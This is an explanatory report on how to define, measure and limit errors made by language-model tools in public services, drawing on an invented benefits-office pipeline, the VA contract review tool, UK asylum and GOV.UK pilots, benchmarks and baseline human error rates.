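# Measuring and reducing errors in language-model decision tools for public services

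## What these tools do and how they go wrong

Public bodies use large language models to read documents, summarise cases, answer questions about entitlements and recommend decisions. A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model's mistake can lead a benefits office to refuse someone who is entitled to help (a wrongful denial) or approve someone who is not (a wrongful grant). How often that happens depends on the model, but also on the scan of the document, the written instructions, the software that receives the answer and the person who signs it off.

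### What a model does with a case file

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again on the longer sequence. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are often billions of numbers. The developer adjusted these during training until the model predicted the training text well, then trained it further to follow instructions.

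When a model "reads" a payslip, the software gives it the payslip's text with a set of instructions, and the model continues the sequence with an answer. It does not look anything up unless an engineer has connected it to a database. Each token of the answer depends on the supplied text and on patterns learned in training, which usually favor the same answer. If the payslip clearly shows gross pay of $1,150, those digits become by far the most likely tokens where the answer calls for gross pay. If the figure is smudged, another number may well become the most likely, because answers of this kind have a number there, and the model produces it by the same process. Instructions can make "not found" more likely in such a case but cannot guarantee it.

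Every model also has a maximum input length. If the software cuts a document to fit, the model has no access to the rest.

### One case through the pipeline

In this invented example, a county office handles 10,000 income checks a month for a benefit. Applicants upload payslips, and a tool built on a language model fills in ten fields: employee, employer, pay period start, pay period end, payment date, pay frequency, gross pay, deductions, net pay and year-to-date gross pay. It then recommends "eligible" or "ineligible". To be eligible, an applicant must have a gross income below $2,500 a month.

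One applicant earns $1,150 every two weeks, or 26 times a year. That averages $2,491.67 a month, about eight dollars under the eligibility limit. She photographs her payslip and uploads it. Text extraction software turns the picture into characters, though some models take the image directly. Payslips often print this period's pay beside the total for the year, and extraction can run the two columns together. Next, the software assembles the prompt, the full text given to the model, from the rule, the list of fields, the required answer format and the extracted text. The model then generates ten named values and a recommendation. Coded checks may follow, such as a check against a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the required fields and their types. Finally, a caseworker sees the recommendation, perhaps with the payslip beside it, and decides.

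The pipeline is the whole chain from uploaded document to recommendation and human review. Each step uses the previous step's output. If extraction turns $1,150 into $1,750, a model that copies the number correctly still returns the wrong pay, and a caseworker who looks only at the ten fields has no reason to question it.

In the invented county, 80% of applicants are eligible, which is 8,000 people a month. The tool gets 3% of its recommendations wrong, or 300 a month, split evenly between wrongful denials and wrongful grants. The 150 wrongful denials affect 1.9% of eligible applicants, while the 150 wrongful grants affect 7.5% of ineligible applicants, because that group is smaller. The office cannot observe these figures directly, so staff tested the tool by drawing 400 cases at random and working out the right answers themselves. They found 12 wrong recommendations.

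### Four kinds of error

The applicant's payslip can go wrong in the output in four ways.

| Kind of error | What it means | On the invented payslip | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken structure | The output lacks the form that the receiving software needs | All ten values, legible | The right values, but with a closing bracket missing |
| Omission | The output fails to report something the source contains | "Paid every two weeks", in the footer | Pay frequency left empty |
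| Hallucination | The output states something the source does not contain | No total for the year, because the photo cuts it off | Year to date: $14,950 |
| Misread value | The source contains the value, but the output gives a different one | Gross pay: $1,150 | Gross pay: $1,750 |

Malformed output is usually easy to notice because the case software cannot load it. An empty field is also easy to spot. Omissions are harder to see if nothing marks where the missing fact belonged, such as when a tool skips the second payslip in an upload or leaves a sentence out of a summary. In January 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that omissions in the output of chat tools used by clinicians could affect diagnoses or treatment, according to MeriTalk's *VHA’s AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*.

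The invented $14,950 is harder to spot because it is exactly thirteen times the applicant's gross pay, so it fits everything else on the form. The misread $1,750 does direct harm, because it works out to $3,791.67 a month and causes an eligible applicant to be wrongly denied. Had the tool misread her pay as $1,105 instead, the field would still be wrong but the recommendation would be right. A tool can also copy all ten fields correctly and still make the wrong recommendation, because the prompt states the rule badly or the model misapplies it.

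A wrong number in the output looks like a right one and appears in the same place in the form, and the model generates any explanation by the same token-by-token process that produces the number. Tests of document extraction show that correctly formatted output can contain wrong values. These tests commonly require answers in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% from text and 67.2% from images. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses long PDFs and large forms, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the test of correctness.

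Stronger models may make errors that are harder to notice. In *VAREX* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, broken output structure was the main problem for models below four billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Some returned the equivalent of a blank form instead of the applicant's values. Between two and four billion parameters, the failures shifted towards misread characters, hallucinated values and missed fields. An office that upgrades its model may therefore see the crashes stop and overestimate how accurate the output is.

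### The contract review tool at Veterans Affairs

A real pipeline with a similar outline ran at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025, processing contracts instead of payslips. That February, President Trump ordered a review of the department's contracts within 30 days. The VA has about 76,000 contracts, covering everything from hospital equipment to internet service. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined the effort on 17 March through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk then ran. He finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to write some of the code.

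The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement. Its reporters also looked up contracts on public websites and tried to speak to people who knew what the work involved, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*.

The tool made two passes over each contract. The first prompt asked for ten items, including the contract number, the vendor and the total value in dollars, and told the model to write "Not found" for any it could not find. The second prompt asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's term for a contract the VA could cancel. In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, roughly 2,500 words. In a government contract, those are the opening pages, which contain little more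 than summary information. The pipeline therefore caused omissions, in the sense used above, before the model generated any output.

The tool used older, general-purpose OpenAI models. The experts could not see why the cut was so severe, since OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

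The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, for a total of more than $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls the amounts hallucinated, but it also describes cases in which the tool received an outdated version of a contract or the model misread an irrelevant number on the page as the contract's value. Neither explanation easily accounts for the same figure appearing about 1,100 times. The model could have taken the number from standard text that many contracts share, or it could have fallen back on one guess. Determining which happened requires checking the documents.

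The instructions for the second pass had a different weakness, which was that they did not settle how to decide which contracts were munchable. The prompt sorted contracts by distance from the patient. "Direct patient care", such as a bedside nurse, was safe, as were "necessary consultants" whose work VA staff could not do. Anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care was munchable, and so was any service that in-house staff could easily provide. The prompt did not explain how to count layers or what made a consultant necessary, and it did not tell the model which jobs the VA had staff to do. The model still returned a verdict that sounded reasoned each time. For example, it marked internet service for VA offices as munchable on the grounds that connectivity was several layers away from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it themselves.

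Clearer instructions did not always help either. The prompt listed audits and compliance reviews as exceptions to keep, but the tool still flagged many of them as "soft services", a category that the same prompt told it to cut. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves, the first pass returned "not found" in every field. The second pass still called the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support.

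The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to cancellations, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. These matches do not establish that the tool's flag caused any particular cancellation.

Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had always expected others to vet the list, which he gave to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top. He told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said. He also said VA staff later corrected the wrong dollar values. The department's press secretary similarly told ProPublica that decisions rested on several levels of review by employees, including the specialists responsible for each contract.

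The cancellation figures partly fit that account. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts in June 2025. The VA's inspector general later counted 435 terminated contract actions and another 100 that the department terminated and then reinstated, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). Even if all of these had been on Lavingia's list, most of the flagged contracts would have remained in place. Flagging a contract therefore did not automatically lead to its cancellation, but the totals cannot show whether reviewers caught the tool's errors or kept contracts for other reasons.

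There is also reason to doubt that the department handled contract data carefully at the time. In February 2025, before the tool existed, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. In May the VA sent Congress a list of terminations that it valued at $120.9 billion. The list showed one contract, worth about $74 million, at more than $21 billion. VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who did not know contracting terms, so these errors are not evidence against the AI tool. But they show that the department could send out a grossly wrong figure.

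Whether human reviewers catch a tool's errors is a question for evidence of its own. Earlier in the chain, the gaps are visible in what got through:

- Before the first pass, nothing reliably stopped an outdated contract from going in, and nothing established that the first 10,000 characters held the facts that the decision needed.
- After the first pass, nothing held back an implausible value. One figure repeated 1,100 times went straight into the results, although public databases such as USASpending already listed the correct amounts.
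- Between the passes, nothing stopped a contract about which the tool had found no information at all from receiving a recommendation.
- After the second pass, nothing compared the verdicts with the prompt's own list of exceptions, so audits that the prompt protected stayed on the list.

A later part of the prompt contains "clarifications based on past analysis errors", so somebody did look at early results. All of the clarifications concern contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought they were probably added after a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. Corrections of this kind can add contracts to the list but cannot remove those flagged by mistake.

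ProPublica's account does not mention any test of the tool on contracts that procurement staff had already judged. The reporters were looking for mistakes, so the ones they found cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The tool marked at least 2,000 contracts for cancellation, and the share it marked wrongly remains unknown.

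## Error rates measured so far in public services

Published figures exist for a few other uses of language models in public services. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews in the UK. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers a chatbot that answers the British public's questions about government. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests general-purpose models on questions about food assistance in the United States. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test on UK government guidance.

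| Who measured | On what | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Summaries of asylum interviews, 2024 | Summaries that specialists judged inaccurate or incomplete | 9% |
| Government Digital Service | Questions from the public, latest figure March 2026 | Answers judged accurate | 90% |
| Vals AI | 230 questions about food assistance | Points on an expert checklist that the answers satisfied | 76.93% for the best model, October 2026 |
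| Majithia and colleagues | Up to 7,355 questions about UK guidance | Agreement with a reference answer, from 0 to 1 | Averages of 0.75 to 0.87 |

The hypothetical county's 3% is the share of recommendations that are wrong. None of these figures measures that, so an office using them needs to check what each one counts.

### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. The department tried the tool in two decision-making units during two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first period, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both periods, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

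Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish how many summaries the specialists checked, how many of the faults were false statements and how many were omissions, or how serious they were. A summary that omits a minor date would count the same as one that omits an account of torture. The 9% does not include any faults the specialists missed.

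The department also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar proportion to be sound in each. The reviewers did not attribute any of the faulty decisions to the tool, and the Home Office concluded that it had not affected decision quality. However, the caseworkers in this trial received only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the trial did not test what caseworkers do with the 9% of summaries that were faulty. The result supports a narrower claim, that summaries already approved by experts did no visible harm in a small pilot. Even that claim is hard to assess, because the department did not give the number of decisions reviewed or the proportions found to be sound.

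The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the information in the summaries that passed screening, which matches six of the 26 survey respondents. Only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for the relevant passage.

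The department tested a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Users said it gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries. This is a satisfaction rating, and a caseworker who does not already know what the notes contain may not notice if the tool leaves something out.

The summarisation tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer of 20 April to a question about the error rates of AI in asylum work, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) repeated the 9% and 23% figures from the pilot. On 28 April, Norris answered a second question, about what the department was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Norris wrote that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. The department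 regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. Experts continue to test the output of the policy search tool, and staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox. A similar arrangement for the summaries was still "being set out".

Norris did not say whether specialists would go on checking each summary before use. If they do not, and the pilot's rate holds, about one summary in eleven will reach a caseworker with something wrong or missing. The remaining safeguard is that the caseworker reads the whole transcript. However, the Home Office found that caseworkers with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. The pilot data do not show whether they read just as thoroughly and found their way around more quickly, or skimmed. If they skimmed, the tool saved time by weakening the check that is supposed to catch its errors.

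### Accuracy and unanswered questions in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that draws its answers only from guidance on the government's website. Its developer, the Government Digital Service, ran two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met all the standards of published guidance. The answers that failed often covered only some parts of the question.

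The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope and gave no answer to the rest. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 such questions received an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. Declining to answer (abstention) is often better than giving a wrong answer about someone's benefits. But a developer can raise the accuracy figure by having the tool decline more of the hard questions, so a buyer needs to know both the accuracy rate and the share of questions answered.

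The Government Digital Service graded its own product and did not say which sample produced the 90% figure or how much of the grading was done by software. Its staff reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the second pilot, which would be a respectable sample if the figure came from it. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Service's launch announcement of May 2026, reports the same level of performance after more than 15,000 questions from app users but gives no new figure.

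### Food assistance questions in Public Benefits Bench

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The federal government funds it and states run it, ten of them through counties or regions. The same family can qualify in one state and not in another. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, built 459 scenarios around problems that SNAP clients commonly face. It scores models on a random subset of 230.

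Each scenario has an opening question and a set of circumstances. Someone might ask whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and only later mention how large the bonus was or how often the employer pays one. SNAP policy experts validated a checklist for each scenario, with about seven points that a reliable answer should satisfy. A separate grader model checks the tested model's answer against the checklist. The score is the share of all checklist points that the tested model passed.

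In a study first published in June 2026, Vals AI tested 12 models under four conditions. With a single answer and no web search, the models passed 28.2% of the points on average. Web search alone raised the average to 32.7%. When the models had no search but could ask questions in a conversation with another model playing the client, the average was 52.7%. With both search and conversation, it was 58.4%.

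Vals AI concludes that the ability to ask follow-up questions matters much more than search. That is plausible, since a model that receives only the opening question lacks information about the client's circumstances. A tool that receives a complete case file would not have this problem. But part of the 24.5-point gain may come from hints given by the simulated client. Vals AI published one sample conversation, about how long benefits remain on a Missouri client's payment card after eligibility ends. The simulated client's notes listed what a good answer should cover, including the state's rule and the notice period, and the simulated client then asked about both. A real client would be less likely to know to ask about them.

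The best score rose from 68.1% in June, when 12 models were tested, to 76.93% on the leaderboard of 12 October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved that score, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and Meta's Wonder Full with 73.75%. All of these scores come from the condition with both search and conversation. Later versions did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, less than Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, compared with 66.51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An office that has tested one version therefore cannot assume that an upgrade will do at least as well.

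The share of clients who would get a fully correct answer could be much lower than the top score of 77%. If a model had an independent 77% chance of passing each of seven points, it would pass all seven in only 16% of scenarios. The real share is probably higher, because a model that has found the right rule will tend to get several points right at once, but Vals AI does not publish it. Not every missed point is a harmful error. For example, the Missouri notes include a warning that large balances attract thieves, and an answer without that warning could still give the client the correct deadline.

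The grader is another source of uncertainty. Vals AI compared the grader's marks with those of SNAP experts on 124 checklist points and found that they agreed on 80.6%. The grader failed 15 points that the experts passed, and passed 7 that the experts failed. If that pattern holds across the test, the published scores are somewhat too low.

The experts who reviewed the results found that models repeatedly struggled with three things: procedures that differ between local offices and that no public website describes, recent changes in the law, and questions that combine several rules, such as income deductions for a self-employed person. The scores by topic provide limited information. Questions about denials had the lowest average, 41.2%, but there were only three of them.

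### UK guidance without access to the website

The Open Data Institute, a non-profit research organisation in London, worked with NASA and university researchers on a larger set of questions. They collected 2,781 pages from the UK government's website and had a language model write 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from them. The questions were written as if by people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, in the style of posts on forums such as Reddit. In the published results, seven models answered 7,355 of these questions, and four ChatGPT models answered 500. None of the models searched the web, so this tests what general-purpose models have retained from training. GOV.UK Chat has an easier task because it looks up the guidance.

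To score each answer, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split it into single claims and checked each one against the reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For example, if the reference answer contains 10 facts and a model makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, then precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is 0.86.

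Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For every model, the median was higher than the average, because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B said adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, an error that would have caused a parent needless expense and stress. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat declined 12% of in-scope questions.

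The scores may be too low or too high. Reference answers averaged only about 500 characters, so a correct detail missing from them could count against the model. The grader may also have been too lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average almost 17 more claims than the reference answer contained, yet it could reach 0.87 only if the grader accepted at least 77% of its claims on average. A short reference answer can support that many claims if the model repeats itself or the software splits facts very finely. Otherwise, the grader was too lenient. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and saw only minor disagreement with the grader, but they did not publish a rate. Three people also reviewed 100 of the question-and-answer pairs, and the scoring relies on the rest being correct.

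The results only partly support the Institute's warning that models became less accurate when researchers made them more concise. When researchers gave the 11 models three sample answers to imitate, six made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, by between 0.01 and 0.05. Across all 11 models, six scores fell and five rose.

### Error rates without the new tools

Whether a 9% rate of faulty summaries is high depends partly on how often agencies already make errors. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that in the United States, error rates are 20–40% in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system and 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, but the original sources support weaker claims.

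The federal case and procedural error rate for SNAP covers households whose benefits a state denied, ended or suspended. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, states made at least one mistake in 44.5% of these cases in fiscal year 2023. The mistake could be in the decision, the procedure, the timing or the letter to the household, so a correct refusal counts as an error if the state sent the letter late. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and another 2% had too little information to tell.

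That is still about one in six. Rates also differ widely between states. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a national rate for all mistakes of 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, compared with 7.07% in South Dakota and 82.30% in Georgia. The national figure would therefore be a poor baseline for an office in South Dakota.

For households that receive SNAP, the government uses a different measure, the payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. USDA (2026) put it at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. The rate excludes people whom a state wrongly turned away.

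The 20–40% range for workers' compensation comes from *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The program pays federal employees who cannot work because of an injury. In 2006 its managers reviewed samples of payments in six district offices. In five of them, more than 20% of payments were either inaccurate or lacked documents to support the amount, and in one office the share was 43%. Among initial payments, reviewers found calculation errors in 14% and could not verify another 14%. The range therefore combines wrong amounts with missing paperwork. It also covers only how much the program paid, not whether examiners accepted the right people.

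For the same program in the same year, the Department of Labor reported an improper payment rate of 0.04%, or an estimated $703,000 out of more than $1.8 billion. The department measured errors by dollar amount and checked each payment against the claim file. If a claimant had returned to work without reporting it, the file was also wrong, so the department counted the payment as proper. A vendor could truthfully cite either 43% or 0.04% as the human error rate to beat.

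Appeal outcomes are another possible baseline, though an unrepresentative one. GAO's *Office Of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2002) reviewed a sample of about 8,100 appealed decisions and estimated that appeal bodies overturned or sent back 25% of them because of problems with the original handling. The sample includes only decisions that claimants chose to contest, so the rate for all decisions could be far lower. It also leaves out wrongful grants, because claimants don't appeal payments they should not have received.

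The 3% error rate of the invented county office's tool can't be compared directly with the 17% error rate for SNAP, because the 3% is a share of all recommendations, while the 17% is a share of refusals and terminations. Each month the tool recommends "ineligible" correctly for 1,850 people and wrongly for 150, so 7.5% of its recommended denials are wrong. That is the closest equivalent to the SNAP figure, but the comparison still favors the tool, because the tool only checks income. A SNAP caseworker may also have to decide who belongs to the household, which deductions apply and whether a work requirement has an exception.

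Existing error rates show that keeping the current process is not a safe default. If an agency already wrongly refuses many people, a tool that makes some mistakes could still reduce the total. But existing rates can't show whether a particular tool will do so, because caseworkers may correct its errors, miss them or make new ones. Finding out requires staff to work on comparable cases with and without the tool, under the same definition of an error. This comparison can give a very different result from comparing the tool with past error rates. In a trial in Colorado, Magesh and colleagues found that an AI tool did clearly better than the agency's historical record but no better than staff working without it under the same test conditions.

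## Defining an error and building the test set

Before an office can measure its tool's errors, it has to decide what counts as one. The work has five steps: name the decision, list the ways it can be wrong, set a limit for each, select the test cases, and settle the right answer to every case. Staff should finish the first three steps before anyone sees a result. Otherwise they may, perhaps without noticing, choose a definition of error that makes the tool look acceptable.

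### The decision and the ways it can go wrong

In the invented county, the decision is whether the payslips an applicant has uploaded show a gross income below $2,500 a month. Suppose an applicant earns more than that from two jobs but uploads payslips from only one, which pays less than the limit. Under this definition, the tool is right to recommend "eligible", because the payslips don't show the other wage. If the office asked instead whether the applicant is entitled, the same recommendation would be a wrongful grant. Both definitions are reasonable, but the second also counts errors caused by incomplete uploads rather than by the tool.

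The list of possible errors should include wrongful denials, wrongful grants, wrong values that leave the recommendation unchanged, and cases with no usable output. If the tool may decline a case, the office should count declined cases separately.

Tests of a decision tool can easily overlook errors in the letters it sends. In July 2026, GAO's chief scientist described to Congress an audit of automated decisions on death benefits for veterans' families. Almost all the decisions and letters had legal or procedural problems, especially in the notices that the law requires (Thomas 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). The audit, the VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims*, questioned roughly $2.7 million in costs. Auditors can question a payment because it broke a rule or because it lacked support, so that sum is not a total of wrongful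 grants. A test that checked only whether the software should have granted the benefit would have missed the faulty letters.

Outdated rules also belong on the list. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) covers software that generates decisions on death claims using staff-written rules rather than a language model. From a statistical sample of 150 claims, auditors estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 claims, or 83%, contained an error, according to MeriTalk. Late updates caused some of the incorrect payments, according to the audit. A language-model tool has the same weakness if its prompt still contains last year's income limit.

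### Errors among denials

The invented county's overall error rate of 3% breaks down like this in a month:

| | Tool recommends "eligible" | Tool recommends "ineligible" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant is eligible | 7,850 | 150 | 8,000 |
| Applicant is ineligible | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Recommended denials are wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% for recommended grants. A caseworker who sees only the overall error rate of 3% can't tell that a recommended denial is about four times as likely to be wrong as a recommended grant.

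Tools with the same 3% error rate can make very different mistakes. If all 300 errors were wrongful denials, the tool would recommend 2,300 denials, and 13% of them would be wrong. If all 300 were wrongful grants, it would recommend 1,700 denials, and none of them would be wrong.

The share of applicants who are eligible also matters. Suppose the county's tool moves to an office where 95% of applicants are eligible, and it still wrongly denies 1.9% of eligible people and wrongly approves 7.5% of ineligible people. Out of 10,000 cases, it now makes about 178 wrongful denials, 38 wrongful grants and 462 correct denials. The overall error rate falls to 2.2%, but 28% of the tool's recommended denials are wrong.

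Real agencies can have the same problem with unfavourable decisions. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) looked only at cases in which the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the branch of the VA that pays benefits, proposed or made cuts to a veteran's compensation. Auditors estimated that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 such cases in 2024, or 34%. VBA reports far better accuracy for its claims in general, but the two figures are based on different definitions. The auditors counted incomplete notices, wrong effective dates, mistakes in rating documents and cases that staff closed too early, according to California American Legion's *One third of veteran disability reduction cases had errors*. So the 34% is not the share of veterans whose payments VBA wrongly cut. The auditors did not publish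 separate rates for wrong outcomes and faulty paperwork, so a reader cannot tell how many veterans lost money through these errors.

### Correct fields and correct cases

A tool that fills in several fields has at least two accuracy rates. Field-level accuracy is the share of individual values that are right. Case-level accuracy, for the extraction step, is the share of records in which every value is right. If each of the county's ten fields is right 99% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent, then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of records will be fully correct. In a month of 10,000 cases, about 960 records would contain at least one wrong value. To get 99% of records fully correct, the tool would need about 99.9% accuracy on each field.

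Errors are rarely independent, since one blurred photograph can spoil several fields at once. If a record has ten fields and each is 99% accurate, it contains 0.1 wrong values on average. The share of faulty records can then range from 1%, if errors always affect all ten fields together, to 10%, if no record has more than one error. Independent errors would make about 9.6% of records faulty, which is close to the worst case, so an office has to count faulty records directly to find its actual rate.

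Only gross pay and pay frequency are used to calculate monthly income, so many faulty records still lead to the right recommendation. An engineer needs the error rate for each field to know what to fix, while the head of the office needs the rate of wrong recommendations.

The VA publishes accuracy rates by claim and by issue, and the two are far apart. An issue is a single medical condition, and a claim can include several. *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (GAO, 2014) gives the example of a claim with five conditions, one of them decided wrongly. The claim counts as 80% accurate by issue and, if the error affects the veteran's benefits, 0% accurate by claim.

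At a congressional hearing in April 2026, VBA's Margarita Devlin said accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* gives Devlin's figure as 93.95% and identifies it as an issue-level rate over 12 months. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that the VA's claim-level rate was 83.31%. By that measure, about one claim in six contained an error. Cohen (2026) pointed out in a letter to the department that the VA's dashboard had shown an even lower claim-level rate at the end of February, 81.73% over three months.

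Sandra Flint, another VBA official, defended the issue-level rate at the hearing, saying it shows what is happening inside a claim, whereas the claim-level rate counts a whole claim as wrong for a single mistake. That makes the issue-level rate useful for managing the work, but it is a poor lead figure for the public because a veteran receives a decision on a whole claim. The issue-level rate can also look steady while the claim-level rate falls. An older, undated copy of VBA's *Detailed Claims Data* shows 12-month rates of 96.04% by issue and 91.02% by claim. The 2026 figures are two points lower by issue and nearly eight points lower by claim, although the periods behind them may not match exactly.

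The compounding formula overstates the VA's gap. Claims contained 4.9 issues on average in 2013. At 94% accuracy on each issue, independent errors would leave only 74% of such claims correct, well below 83%. Errors probably cluster in difficult claims, and many claims have fewer issues than the average. VBA also counted the two rates differently when GAO examined them. A wrong rating for one condition that left the veteran's current payment unchanged counted as an error in the issue-level rate but not in the claim-level rate. GAO estimated that counting all such errors would have lowered the claim-level rate by about two points. GAO recommended that VBA explain the two measures publicly and has since marked the recommendation as implemented.

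All of these rates combine claims processed with and without Automated Decision Support, the AI tool at issue in the hearing, which gathers evidence for an employee who then decides. The rates therefore don't support GovCIO Media's conclusion that AI-assisted tools raised accuracy, or the link that Democrats on the committee drew between the tool and falling accuracy. Cohen asked the VA how many claims had gone through the tool and how many of those had errors. Those counts would be a first step toward measuring the tool's effect.

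### Limits from the cost of each error

Once the office has its list, it needs a maximum acceptable rate for each kind of error, and these rates should differ if the harms differ. A wrongful denial can leave a household short of rent, and the office may have to process the case again. The Veterans of Foreign Wars made a similar point about rework in its statement for the April hearing. Gallucci wrote in *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes* that faster processing gains nothing if poor quality sends a claim into repeated appeals. A wrongful grant costs public money, and it can also hurt the recipient if the agency later demands repayment.

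Suppose the invented benefit is $200 a month and each kind of error lasts four months on average, so each error misdirects $800. The county decides that losing a dollar harms a poor household three times as much as it harms the county. With that weighting, a wrongful denial costs $2,400 and a wrongful grant costs $800, so the tool's 150 errors of each kind cost $480,000 a month.

A rival tool makes 80 wrongful denials and 320 wrongful grants. It makes 400 errors instead of 300, but they cost less, at $448,000, so the county would be better off with the less accurate tool. The rival avoids 70 wrongful denials and adds 170 wrongful grants, so it does less harm whenever a wrongful denial is more than 170 ÷ 70, or about 2.4, times as bad as a wrongful grant. The weight therefore doesn't have to be exactly three, and officials who can't agree on a dollar figure may still agree on whether the weight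 is above or below 2.4.

To turn costs into limits, suppose the county will tolerate $240,000 of harm a month and allots half to each kind of error:

- For wrongful denials, $120,000 ÷ $2,400 = 50 a month, or 0.6% of the 8,000 eligible applicants.
- For wrongful grants, $120,000 ÷ $800 = 150 a month, or 7.5% of the 2,000 ineligible applicants.

The tool just meets the limit for wrongful grants but makes three times as many wrongful denials as allowed. The two limits together allow 200 errors, or 2% of cases. A single 2% limit would work badly here, because a tool with 100 errors of each kind would meet it while refusing twice as many eligible people as the county allows. How many errors to allow in total and how to divide them between the two kinds are policy choices, so an accountable official should make them, not the vendor.

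The same costs can guide individual decisions. If the chance that an applicant is eligible is *p*, recommending a denial has an expected cost of *p* × $2,400, and recommending a grant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $800. Denial has the lower expected cost only when *p* is below 25%. A tool that recommends denial whenever an applicant is probably ineligible uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors cost the same.

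Financial penalties can push an agency the other way. According to USDA, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. That rate doesn't count people wrongly denied benefits, so a state can reduce its risk of a penalty by refusing doubtful cases. A separate limit on wrongful denials guards against this. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets goals of at most 6% for payment errors and at most 1% for errors in cases covered by the federal case and procedural error rate. The second goal is ambitious given a national rate of about 44%.

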